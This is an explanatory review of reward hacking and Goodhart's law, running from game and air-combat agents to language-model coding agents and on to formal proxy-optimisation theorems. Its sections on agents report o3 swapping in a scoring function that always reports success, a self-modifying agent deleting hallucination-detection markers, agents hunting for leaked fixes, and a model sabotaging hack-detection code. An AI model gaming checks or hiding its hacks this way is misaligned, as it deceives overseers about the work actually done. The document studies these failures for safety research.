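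After that, the teams developed tactics the researchers had hoped for. The hiders blocked the doorways with boxes, and the seekers used ramps to get over the walls. But they also found more flaws in the simulated physics. An agent could apply a force to itself whether or not it was touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box could push itself along and "surf" the box to the hiders' shelter. Hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at an angle that sent the ramps through the wall.

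The hiders eventually learned to stop box surfing by locking the boxes in place before the seekers could use them. An opponent can therefore sometimes close a loophole that the designers missed, if it is losing because of the loophole and has some way to respond. The seekers had no way to stop hiders from running away forever, so the researchers had to fix that themselves.

### Chasing a target on the ground

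Chasing can go wrong even when the target does nothing to escape. In *Addressing Undesirable Emergent Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning UAS Ground Target Tracking*, Hannah Lehman, Hackett and Valasek trained a simulated fixed-wing drone to keep a target in view of a camera that could not swivel. The reward depended on how close the target was to the centre of the picture, and the agent learned to dive at the target. The reward and episode length both looked stable during training, so the usual charts did not show the dive.

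The researchers added a penalty for dropping too low. This greatly reduced the diving, but many drones still dived and pulled out before they hit the ground, and none learned to circle the target. Episodes stayed at about 400 time steps with all four learning algorithms, although the rewards differed a lot. The team concluded that centring the picture was desirable, but that the main goal was to keep the target in view for a long time.

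Further changes to the reward roughly doubled the length of the episodes, but the largest gains came from changing what the agent controlled. A conventional flight controller took over the elevator, throttle, ailerons and rudder, so the agent could command higher-level quantities such as speed and bank angle, and episodes grew from about 400 steps to 1,350. The team then limited the agent to choosing the bank angle, twice a second instead of 100 times. Episodes ended up about 49 times as long as at the start, and the drone no longer hit the ground. The agent now had far fewer ways to exploit the reward, and each choice affected the reward more clearly.

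A well-known story about a drone with a bad reward function describes a simulation that was never run. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who headed AI testing for the US Air Force, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in May 2023. In his account, a simulated drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator had the final say on each strike. The drone killed the operator for getting in the way. After training that penalized this, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator was using. Many news outlets reported this as a real simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and that it was a thought experiment the Air Force had never run.

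The story plausibly illustrates a missing term in a score, but it is not evidence that any system behaved this way. An agent could have learned this by trial and error only if someone had built a simulator in which the drone could attack its own operator and still earn points for later strikes.

### Reward terms in simulated air combat

Most learning agents in air combat research get a mixture of rewards for the outcome, distance, angles and altitude. *Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020), a thesis on creating simulated opponents for pilot training, reviews several such mixtures.

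Ma, Ma and Song rewarded an agent at every step for its position relative to the opponent, with the highest reward directly behind the opponent and the lowest directly in front. Toubman warns that this reward might stop an agent from temporarily accepting a worse position, such as during a defensive turn that sets up a later shot. The risk is smaller with a discount factor close to 1.

Leuenberger and Wiering used a cannon fight in which five hits destroyed an aircraft. The agent got 5 points for each hit, lost 25 if the opponent destroyed it, and earned up to 0.1 per step for altitude, which kept it in the air. Before discounting, 250 steps at maximum altitude earn 25 points, as much as shooting the opponent down. With a discount factor of 0.99, the altitude reward can never total more than 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, and fighting is worth more. The discount factor can therefore determine whether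 the score favors fighting or staying high, even though it isn't part of the reward function.

Yao and colleagues scored each fight at the end, with 0.7 of the weight on the outcome, 0.2 on the share of time spent safely and 0.1 on the share of missiles that hit. A draw counted as a third of a win, so an agent that avoids the fight completely and draws scores 0.7 × 1/3 + 0.2 = 0.43. Suppose an agent that fights is safe for half the time, and half its missiles hit when it wins but none hit when it loses. It scores 0.85 for a win and 0.10 for a loss. On these assumptions, fighting gives a higher expected score only if the chance of winning is above about 44 per cent. Avoiding fights at lower odds may be sensible for a lone patrol, but it would be bad for an aircraft defending something. Toubman points out that the safety term also causes a problem when two aircraft work together, because one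 may need to accept danger briefly so that the other can get a good shot.

### When a hit is partly luck

In Toubman's own simulator experiments, a missile that reached its target destroyed it only with some probability, which fell the further the missile had flown. A reward for winning therefore sometimes punished good tactics and rewarded bad ones. This luck averages out slowly. It takes about 180 fights with each of two tactics that win 70 and 60 per cent of the time to make the gap between them twice its standard error. Toubman's training runs lasted 100 or 150 fights in total.

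Two learning aircraft fought one opponent that followed a fixed script. The learners chose from a library of ready-made rules, such as firing when an enemy is within a certain range. Each rule had a weight that set its chance of selection, and after each fight the program raised or lowered the weights of the rules it had used, depending on the reward. Toubman compared three reward functions:

- *Win or loss*: 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.
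- *Expert terms*: three quarters of the reward for winning, an eighth for the use of missiles and an eighth for the use of time. A winning team earned more for firing few missiles and finishing quickly, and a losing team earned more for firing many and lasting longer.
- *Chance of a hit*: a reward for each missile that reached its target, equal to its probability of destroying it, whether or not it would have done so.

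A fight normally ends with the first hit, so for the third function Toubman made the missiles harmless and let the fight continue. Each missile earns its chance of hitting multiplied by the chance that all earlier missiles would have missed. If the first missile has a 0.1 chance of hitting, it earns 0.1. If the second has a 0.8 chance, it earns 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Together they earn 0.82, which is the chance that at least one of them would have hit, 1 − 0.9 × 0.2. When both sides fire, each side's total is its chance of having landed the first hit. The third function therefore rewards nearly the same thing as the first, but averages out the luck of each missile.

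Toubman ran each reward function 150 times against each of four kinds of opponent behaviour. The table gives the average win rates after learning.

| Opponent | Win or loss | Expert terms | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.715 | 0.728 | 0.792 |
| Fires only at close range | 0.645 | 0.610 | 0.723 |
| Evades missiles | 0.571 | 0.574 | 0.683 |
| Mixture of the three | 0.609 | 0.586 | 0.660 |
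| Average | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.715 |

Rewarding the chance of a hit was best in every row and improved the average win rate by 12.6 per cent over the plain win-or-loss reward, but it didn't make the agents learn faster. In an earlier version of the experiment, Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2015) found gains of 10 to 19.4 per cent over the other two functions (*Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations*). Both results come from the same research group and similar simulators, so one is only a partial check on the other.

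The expert terms were supposed to give the agents something to learn from when they lost, but they did slightly worse on average than the plain reward. Toubman attributes this to the added terms and says that other weights might have worked better. The thesis's formulas suggest a more specific reason. The program never lowered a rule's weight by more than 25 points, and every reward of 0.25 or less triggered the full reduction. A losing team could earn at most 1/8 + 1/8 = 0.25. If the program followed these formulas, every loss had the same effect on the rules, however well the team did, and the expert terms only changed how much the agents learned from a win.

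All three functions measured success by winning, but the purpose was to give pilots useful practice, which a higher win rate doesn't guarantee. Toubman and colleagues acknowledge that training needs realistic opponents, and that they rewarded optimal behaviour because it is easier to measure than realism.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In 2020 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to see whether AI could fly an F-16 in simulated close combat, and to build trust in it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's program, which came second of eight, behind one from the company Heron Systems. Lockheed's program also beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course by five fights to none.

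The contest rules were themselves a proxy for air combat. An aircraft damaged its opponent without firing anything, by keeping it inside a narrow cone in front of its own nose at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. The damage per second was (3,000 − distance) / 2,500, so a second of good aim at 500 feet did five times as much damage as a second at 2,500 feet. An aircraft that flew below 1,000 feet lost, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw. The programs received the opponent's exact position, speed and health. A win counted the same whether the winner was untouched or almost destroyed.

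Lockheed's team trained three flying policies and a fourth that chose between them ten times a second. One of the three tried to get behind the opponent and stay there. Its reward, which fighter pilots helped design, used two angles: how far the agent's nose pointed away from the opponent, and how far the agent was from the spot directly behind the opponent's tail. The reward for the other two, the "shooters", used only the first of these angles. The values below are calculated from the reward formulas, leaving out the other terms.

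| Position | Both angles | Own aim only |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent and pointing at it | +1 | 0 (the maximum) |
| Nose to nose | −1 | 0 (the maximum) |
| Opponent behind and pointing at the agent | −1 | −1 |
| Tail to tail, flying apart | 0 | −1 |

When the score includes both angles, flying nose to nose is as bad as having the opponent on one's tail, but when it includes only the agent's own aim, flying nose to nose is as good as being safely behind the opponent. The shooter policies therefore learned to attack from every side, including head on. They still lost points if the opponent aimed accurately at them, so a head-on attack was only worthwhile for an agent that could aim first or better.

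Head-on gun attacks played a large part in the program's win over the pilot. Air Force training rules forbid such attacks because of the risk of collision, but the contest allowed them. The result is strong evidence that the program could out-aim a skilled pilot under the contest's rules, and weaker evidence about a fight with real guns, imperfect sensors and a serious risk of collision.

The other terms in Lockheed's rewards also addressed problems that the team had foreseen or run into. A reward for closing in on the opponent from behind shrank at short range so that the agent would not overshoot, and a later version of the pursuing policy also lost points for getting too close. Every policy lost points for flying too low.

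The switching policy did not do best with the reward closest to the contest's own scoring. One version was rewarded only for good aim and penalized only for the opponent's good aim, which closely matched the contest's damage rule. Over 300 test fights, it won 91 more than it lost. Two versions that added small penalties for pointing away from the opponent and for flying low won 119 and 126 more than they lost. These two also trained from a slightly different mix of starting positions, so the extra penalties may not explain the whole difference.

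The team also found that the same networks gave slightly different outputs, by about 0.000001, on a different type of graphics processor. The programs made 50 decisions a second, and the differences built up until some wins became losses. The team dealt with this by cutting off the extra decimal places in training. Such small differences can change the result of a fight, which is a good reason to judge an agent over hundreds of fights instead of five.

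### Scoring by competition

Scoring an agent only by whether it beats another learner avoids most decisions about which terms to include in the objective and how to weight them. In 1994 Craig Reynolds evolved programs that steered simulated vehicles in games of tag. Each program's fitness depended on how well it played against several opponents picked at random from the same population. Reynolds didn't have to write an expert player for them to practise against, or work out what good steering looks like. The programs played very badly at first, but slightly better ones exploited the weaknesses of the rest, and the standard of play rose.

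An agent also receives the reward for winning only once, so it can't collect it repeatedly, as the StarCraft agents did with the reward for shields and the CoastRunners boat did with the reward for targets. Two beginners are evenly matched, so one of them will often win, which gives the search useful feedback from the start.

Scoring only wins and losses doesn't help if beginners can't finish the game. Andrew Nelson and Edward Grant evolved controllers for teams of robots playing a version of capture the flag in a maze. If neither team can find its way around the maze, nobody wins, which is the bootstrap problem. Their fitness function therefore started by rewarding basic driving, a small hand-written proxy, and counted wins and losses only once the robots could move well enough to play. Lockheed's program needed similar help, because an agent that flies at random almost never points its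 nose within a degree or so of the opponent.

In reinforcement learning, the usual form of competitive scoring is self-play, in which a learner trains against copies of itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) compares 22 studies, at least nine of which used self-play. Self-play makes progress harder to measure, because two equal copies each win about half of their decisive games, whether they are beginners or experts. The win rate during training can therefore stay at 50 per cent whether the agents improve a great deal or not at all. Researchers have to test the agent separately against opponents that don't change. Lockheed's team used five such opponents, with 25 matches against each.

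Agents trained against each other can also cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner facing an opponent who mostly plays rock will learn to play paper. The opponent then learns scissors, the first learner switches to rock, and so on. Each change beats the current opponent, so the scores look like steady progress, but after three changes a player is back where it started. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano saw this in the late 1990s when they evolved predator and prey robots against each other. The populations tended to abandon strategies and later rediscover them instead of steadily improving.

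An agent may also become very good at beating the opponents it has met and remain weak against others. Self-play in air combat usually means fighting an identical aircraft, and Pierron and Lahire list the field's reliance on evenly matched fights as one of its main limits. The clearest example comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a program that had learned mainly by self-play, played far better than any human. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat it, and this opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against a strong version of KataGo. Amateurs could beat the opponent, but it had learned to set up a type of position that KataGo misjudged and had rarely met in self-play.

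The usual response is to train against a wide variety of opponents. Lockheed's team started with easy scripted opponents. Once the agent was winning more than half its fights, they added earlier versions of it, the separate flying policies and imitations of other teams' entries. There were 30 opponents besides self-play. The agent more often faced the opponents it struggled against, but each opponent's chance of selection stayed between 0.2 and 11.7 per cent. The minimum kept old opponents in the mix, which helps against cycling because the agent is penalized if it can no longer beat them. DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar (2019) also trained against frozen copies of past players, and added agents trained only to find weaknesses in the current ones.

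Using varied opponents brings back some of the design work that competition was supposed to remove, since somebody has to choose the opponents and decide how often each one appears. The ranking of finished agents also depends on that choice. Lockheed submitted the version with the best total against three test opponents, but another version did better against one of the three. No list of opponents can cover everything, either. KataGo's developers added examples of the troublesome positions to its training, which helped against the original attack, but researchers then trained new attackers against the improved program and still beat it.

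## Observations of language-model searches in use

Many of the hacks described so far became known because they made good stories, and nobody counted the runs behind them. Language models now write and revise programs, often unsupervised, and their operators usually keep logs, which show what ordinary users run into and sometimes how often.

### AlphaEvolve and its scorer

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is an evolutionary algorithm that searches over computer programs. It uses a language model to propose each change, whereas GenProg made random edits. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop. The user supplies written instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate. The system puts earlier programs from its database into a prompt, and the language model returns a modification.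 The system then runs and scores the new program, and adds it to the database if it works and ranks high enough. It also keeps some variety in the database, for example in program length, so that one family of programs doesn't take over.

The evaluator is the fitness function. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), a candidate is often a program that searches for an answer. The evaluator gives the program a fixed amount of time and scores the best answer it finds. One such problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping.

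A newer interface automates even more of the setup. The user describes a problem in a chat window, and an assistant drafts the instructions, the starting program and the evaluator. The user's main job is then to make sure that a high score reflects a good solution.

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians from universities in the US and Europe who used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems for three months and ran more than 2,300 experiments. The researchers interviewed them after three or four weeks, read their discussions with the AlphaEvolve team, and logged every set-up and result.

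Reward hacking was a frequent problem with AlphaEvolve. One mathematician reported that the system had created a new type of list and redefined its length. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, but the evaluator has to handle whatever a candidate returns. If a Python scorer calls `len()` on a custom list, Python runs the list's own code to get the length, so a list of three items can pass for a list of a million. The scorer could prevent this by copying the items into an ordinary list and counting those.

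Other problems came from sparse scores. One participant wanted the smallest number of hyperplanes (flat cuts) that slice every edge of a many-dimensional shape. Counting the cuts gave the search little guidance, because an easy arrangement was quick to find and the score didn't show whether a new attempt was any closer to needing one fewer cut. The participant asked about partial credit, but worried that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for missed edges.

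The penalty for missing an edge has to be high. Suppose the search minimises the number of cuts plus a penalty for each missed edge. With a penalty of 0.2, five cuts that miss three edges score 5.6, a better score than the 6 for a complete set of six cuts, so the search could settle on a set that isn't a solution. With a penalty above 1, the best possible score always belongs to a complete set, because one extra cut can slice any missed edge and adds only 1 to the score.

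A full experiment can take days and thousands of language-model calls, so the interface lets users test a set-up first. During the test, a critique agent (another language model) compares the set-up with a list of reward hacks that the AlphaEvolve team has seen. Bäuerle and colleagues found that the agent caught common hacks before the run started, but others still emerged during the search. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Users learned to launch a short run, look at pictures of the results, fix the evaluator and start again.

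The study's users had a stake in the answers, and several published papers on what they found. But Bäuerle and colleagues don't count the hacks or compare runs with and without the critique agent, and they acknowledge that the evidence for their tools is limited. Most of them also work at Google DeepMind, which makes the system. They describe only the hacks that users noticed, although mathematicians are better placed than most to notice them because they can often check a construction directly.

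Even a checked result depends on the scorer. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, a paper from the study, Bérczi (2026) explains that an evolved function's meaning depends on the test cases, penalties, tie-breakers and stopping rule. The problem is worse when AI systems do open-ended research, because nobody can compute the true quality of a research paper. In *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, Akhbari (2026) calls the evaluator the component most exposed to gaming, because the system optimises directly against it.

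### An agent that rewrites itself

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches over coding agents that modify their own code. Each agent consists of a fixed language model and the program around it, which includes its tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its program. The new version then attempts a set of coding tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

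After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20 per cent. It also outperformed the original agent when run with other language models, and on a different benchmark, where it scored 28.9 per cent against 14.2. This is good evidence that most of the gain was real, because a trick that exploited one scorer would be unlikely to help on the other.

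The reward hack appeared in a side experiment on hallucination. The language model sometimes wrote fake tool output, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running the tool. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's program put special markers around records of real tool use. When the model faked a tool call, it tended to copy the markers into its own text, where a checker could find them. An agent got up to 1 point for avoiding faked calls and, once it had done that, up to 1 more for using tools every time. Its score was the average over three tasks.

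In 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 by reducing the hallucinations, for example by removing faked output from the text. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, so selecting the agent with the highest score would have picked it. But it had stopped writing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the checker found nothing even though the hallucinations continued.

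The agents could not see the checking code while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues say that such hacks were more frequent when the code was visible, but they give no figures. Hiding the checking code didn't protect the markers it relied on, because the agents could rewrite the part of the program that contained them.

Self-modification doesn't always make hacking worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured hacking in a line of agents that had evolved for higher grades on other tasks. On 38 held-out cases of kernel engineering (writing fast low-level code), the first agent hacked in 21 cases (55 per cent), a later one in 15 (39 per cent) and a still later one in 12 (32 per cent). An agent designed by people also hacked in 15, so the last agent's three-case advantage over it could easily be luck. The fall from 21 to 12 is more persuasive, but nobody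 has identified which changes caused it.

### Agents working unattended

In AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, hacks appear during a search for higher scores. Language models also hack tests that have no effect on their training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests that they learned to do this earlier, when training rewarded them for high scores.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's model o3 on two sets of tasks. In HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks, o3 hacked in 0.7 per cent of runs. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it hacked in about 30 per cent of runs, more than 43 times as often, and in one task it hacked in every run. METR suggests that o3 hacked more in RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function, which agrees with what Zhang and colleagues saw. But the RE-Bench tasks may also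 have been harder, and the program around the model differed between the two sets.

Most of the hacks exploited the environment. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, but its code found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed. It also disabled the step that made the timing accurate, so the program appeared to take almost no time. In another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

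Unlike earlier reinforcement learners such as the CoastRunners boat, which had no information about what their designers wanted, o3 could sometimes tell that its plan went against the user's intention. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the fast program matched that intention, and it answered no every time, though on some other tasks it reliably answered yes. Adding an instruction not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it, and the model still planned a hack in most runs. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knows of only one who hacked in a similar way, though they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR occasionally saw.

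A year later, hacking interfered with one of METR's main measurements, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the hacks as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Leaving those runs out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three estimates reliable.

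Agents also look for existing solutions when none are available. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) ran nine coding models three times each on 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, including Linux. Such projects keep a history of every change, which can include the fix for the task if the task is carelessly prepared. Gui removed the later history and blocked the network, but nearly every model still looked for the fix, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. The models searched the remaining history first, then searched deleted records, and finally searched the rest of the computer.

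Gui argues that models pick up this habit in training environments that leak answers. This is plausible, but confirming it would require access to the companies' training environments. Some of the behaviour that Gui counts as most serious, such as listing the installed packages, could be legitimate. One of the tasks was to fix a program that failed to link to a library, and an engineer might well check which libraries were installed.

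Other researchers have built tests with deliberate opportunities to hack. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses multi-step tasks in which an agent can skip a check or tamper with the scoring. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as near-copies of test examples in the training data. The security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios. The lowest hacking rates it found are reported in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and the highest in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

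| Source | Tasks | Model | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, June 2025 | HCAST, all runs | o3 | 0.7% |
| METR, June 2025 | RE-Bench | o3 | about 30% |
| Thaman, 2026 | Multi-step tasks with tools | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (lowest of 13) | 0% |
| Thaman, 2026 | Multi-step tasks with tools | DeepSeek-R1-Zero (highest of 13) | 13.9% |
| *BAITBENCH*, August 2026 | Machine learning with planted shortcuts | All models tested | 57.1% of judges' decisions |
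| TechRadar, December 2026 | Gray Swan's 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| TechRadar, December 2026 | Gray Swan's 25 scenarios | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Fakti.bg, December 2026 | Gray Swan's 25 scenarios | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Fakti.bg, December 2026 | Gray Swan's 25 scenarios | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates don't establish a trend, because the tests differ in how tempting the hack is and in what counts as hacking. Even within *BAITBENCH*, the judges found hacking in 82.5 per cent of decisions on one kind of task and 16.3 per cent on another. The rate fell from 70.7 per cent with 100 rows of data to 47.9 per cent with 100,000. A prompt that stressed valid methods lowered the overall rate by only about 6 percentage points, and one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacked more with the prompt than without it.

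Even a low rate of hacking can lead to regular hacks in daily use. An agent that has 20 chances to hack each working day would hack about once every six working days at a rate of 0.8 per cent, and about four times a week at 4.1 per cent.

### What else models learn when they learn to hack

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to hack its training tasks can change how a model behaves on other tasks. They gave a model information about possible hacks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew to be hackable. The model learned the hacks, and it also began to cooperate with malicious requests and fake agreement with its training goals, which nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code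 in 12 per cent of attempts. Standard safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. When the researchers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable in that setting, it kept hacking, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. Because the researchers supplied the information and picked vulnerable environments, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

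*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) examines whether one coding agent can pass its hacks on to another. Some of its experiments also train models on synthetic documents before reinforcement learning, but they use much smaller open models and 1,461 difficult programming-contest problems.

### Hacks that nobody detects

All these rates count only detected hacks. METR tested its two detection methods, reviewing unusually high scores and asking another language model to read the transcripts, on the same runs from an older model. Both methods found the same two hacks, the score review alone found one more, and the language model alone found another two. If the methods were independent, the estimated total would be about six hacks (3 × 4 / 2 = 6), one of which neither method found. The true number is probably higher, since a subtle hack is likely to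 escape both methods. With so few cases, the estimate is rough.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a language model was a very good judge of clear-cut hacks. But much of what a judge detects comes from the agent's own explanations. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) report that judges that falsely accused 5 per cent of honest runs caught 82 per cent of hacks when they could see the agent's reasoning and the prompt that had told it to hack. The judges caught 62 per cent without the prompt, and 44 per cent when they could see only the agent's actions and the results. Researchers had prompted these agents to hack, so hacks that arise on their own may be easier or harder to spot.

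Even a fairly good judge produces mostly false alarms when hacks are rare. If 0.7 per cent of 10,000 runs contain a hack, a judge that catches 62 per cent of those 70 hacks finds about 43, but it also flags about 500 runs without hacks. Someone then has to read all the flagged runs, and METR reviewed its own by hand.

Many agents currently describe their hacks in their written reasoning. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites Thaman's finding that 72 per cent of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale there. METR warns against penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it hacking, because this also rewards hacks that the monitor misses. It suggests using the monitor to find loopholes and then fixing the scoring function.

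A falling hacking rate is hard to interpret. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR, after testing the model, said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. About five months later, Gray Swan found the lowest hacking rate in its comparison in a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's training improved, and the published figures don't contradict it, but the two tests are different, and 25 scenarios can't rule out hacks that the benchmark doesn't recognise.

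## What can be proved about optimising a proxy

Theorems about proxies, unlike case reports and logs, also apply to searches that nobody has run. They assume that some number, usually called the true reward or true value, measures the intended goal perfectly. Designers rarely have such a number, but assuming it exists lets a mathematician work out how it changes as a search raises the proxy.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

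In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise.

- *Regressional*: the proxy is the goal plus some error, so picking the highest score also picks lucky errors. A designer who tests 1,000 walking robots once each and keeps the one that got furthest has probably kept a robot that had a good day.
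- *Extremal*: the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range and stops tracking it at the extremes. The height of the centre of gravity says something about jumping among small creatures, but Krcah's search also reached tall towers that stood still.
- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal go together because of some other factor, so raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. In the example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be longer, so a chatbot trained on a score that favours length learns to write longer answers that are no better.
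- *Adversarial*: the agent manipulates the measurement, as OpenAI's o3 did when it replaced METR's scoring function with one that always reported success.

According to *Embedded Agency*, regressional failure is the easiest to deal with because a designer who knows how noisy the proxy is can correct for the noise with Bayes' rule. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply once the search leaves the range where anyone checked the proxy.

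### The winner's luck

For a simple example of the regressional case, suppose that the candidates' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that each score adds an independent normal error with the same mean and variance. The scores then have variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. The largest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. True values and errors contribute equally to the variance of the scores, so on average half of the winning score comes from the winner's true value. That true value averages about 2.3, while the highest true value among the 1,000 candidates averages about 3.2.

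*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general formula for the gap between the winner's score and its true value as (1 − h²) × σ × κ. Here h² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between candidates, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is the expected maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one per candidate. With the numbers above, the gap is 0.5 × 1.41 × 3.24 = 2.3.

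The same paper works out what happens when a system accepts any change that seems to help. Suppose a change makes the system worse by 1 point, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 point. The change will look like an improvement about 16 per cent of the time. On average in those cases, the measurement overstates the change's effect by 1.53 points, so a loss of 1 point looks like a gain of 0.53.

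When the errors are normally distributed, the winner's true value still rises as the search tries more candidates, only more slowly than it would with a perfect measure. That can change if the errors have heavy tails, meaning extreme errors are far more common than under a normal distribution.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves one result for heavy-tailed errors and one for light-tailed errors. In both, the score is the true value plus an independent error, and the search keeps only candidates that score above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the surviving candidates eventually returns towards the average for all candidates. Extreme errors are then much more common than extreme true values, so a candidate with an extreme score is probably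 an ordinary one with a huge error. If the error has a very light tail, like the normal distribution's, and the true value has no upper limit, then the survivors' average true value rises without limit as the threshold rises.

A simulator bug can have much the same effect as a heavy tail. Suppose the normal errors stay as before, but one candidate in 1,000 also triggers a bug that adds a random amount between 0 and 1,000 to its score, whatever its true value. The table gives approximate averages.

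| Candidates tried | Winner's score, no bug | Winner's true value, no bug | Best true value available | Winner's true value with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

With 100 candidates the bug hardly matters, because there is a 90 per cent chance that none of them triggers it. With 10,000, the winner is almost certainly the candidate whose score the bug raised most, and that candidate is no better than one picked at random. A designer who tested the scoring rule on a small search would have no warning of this.

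Simulations in *Whether or Where?* (2026) agree with the theory. They select the candidate with the highest proxy score out of N, for N up to 512, under 162 combinations of error type and other settings. With normal errors, the true value of the selected candidate rose steadily as N grew. With the heaviest-tailed errors, it rose and then fell at every correlation tested between the proxy and the true value, though a stronger correlation made the fall later and smaller. When the size of the errors varied, selection could do worse than picking at random, and in one of the failing cases the proxy still ranked candidates with an accuracy of 0.828.

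El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the proxy is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses "benign" for the case where the goal has the heavier tail and optimisation stays useful.

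The assumption that a proxy's error is independent of the true value is demanding, and real proxies seem to violate it. Kwa and colleagues show its importance with a proxy that is right on average at every true value. Candidates with true values between −1 and 1 get a normal error with variance 4, and the proxy scores all others exactly. A score of 8 then almost certainly belongs to a mediocre candidate with a large error, because a true value of 8 is far rarer than an error that large. Selecting for higher scores therefore stops helping once the winner's true value gets close to 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1.) *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and finds that the outcome also depends on how the goal and the error are linked.

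Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, networks trained to predict which text people would prefer. The models' scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. But other researchers have seen language models get worse when optimised hard against such scores. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are dependent, so text that gets a high score through an error may also tend to be bad.

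### What the score leaves out

Even a score without noise can mislead if it leaves out something that matters. Suppose a delivery robot divides ten units of effort between speed, s, and safety, m. The true objective is √s + √m, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before, but the designer scores only √s.

| Speed (s) | Safety (m) | Proxy, √s | True value, √s + √m |
|---|---|---|---|
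| 1 | 9 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
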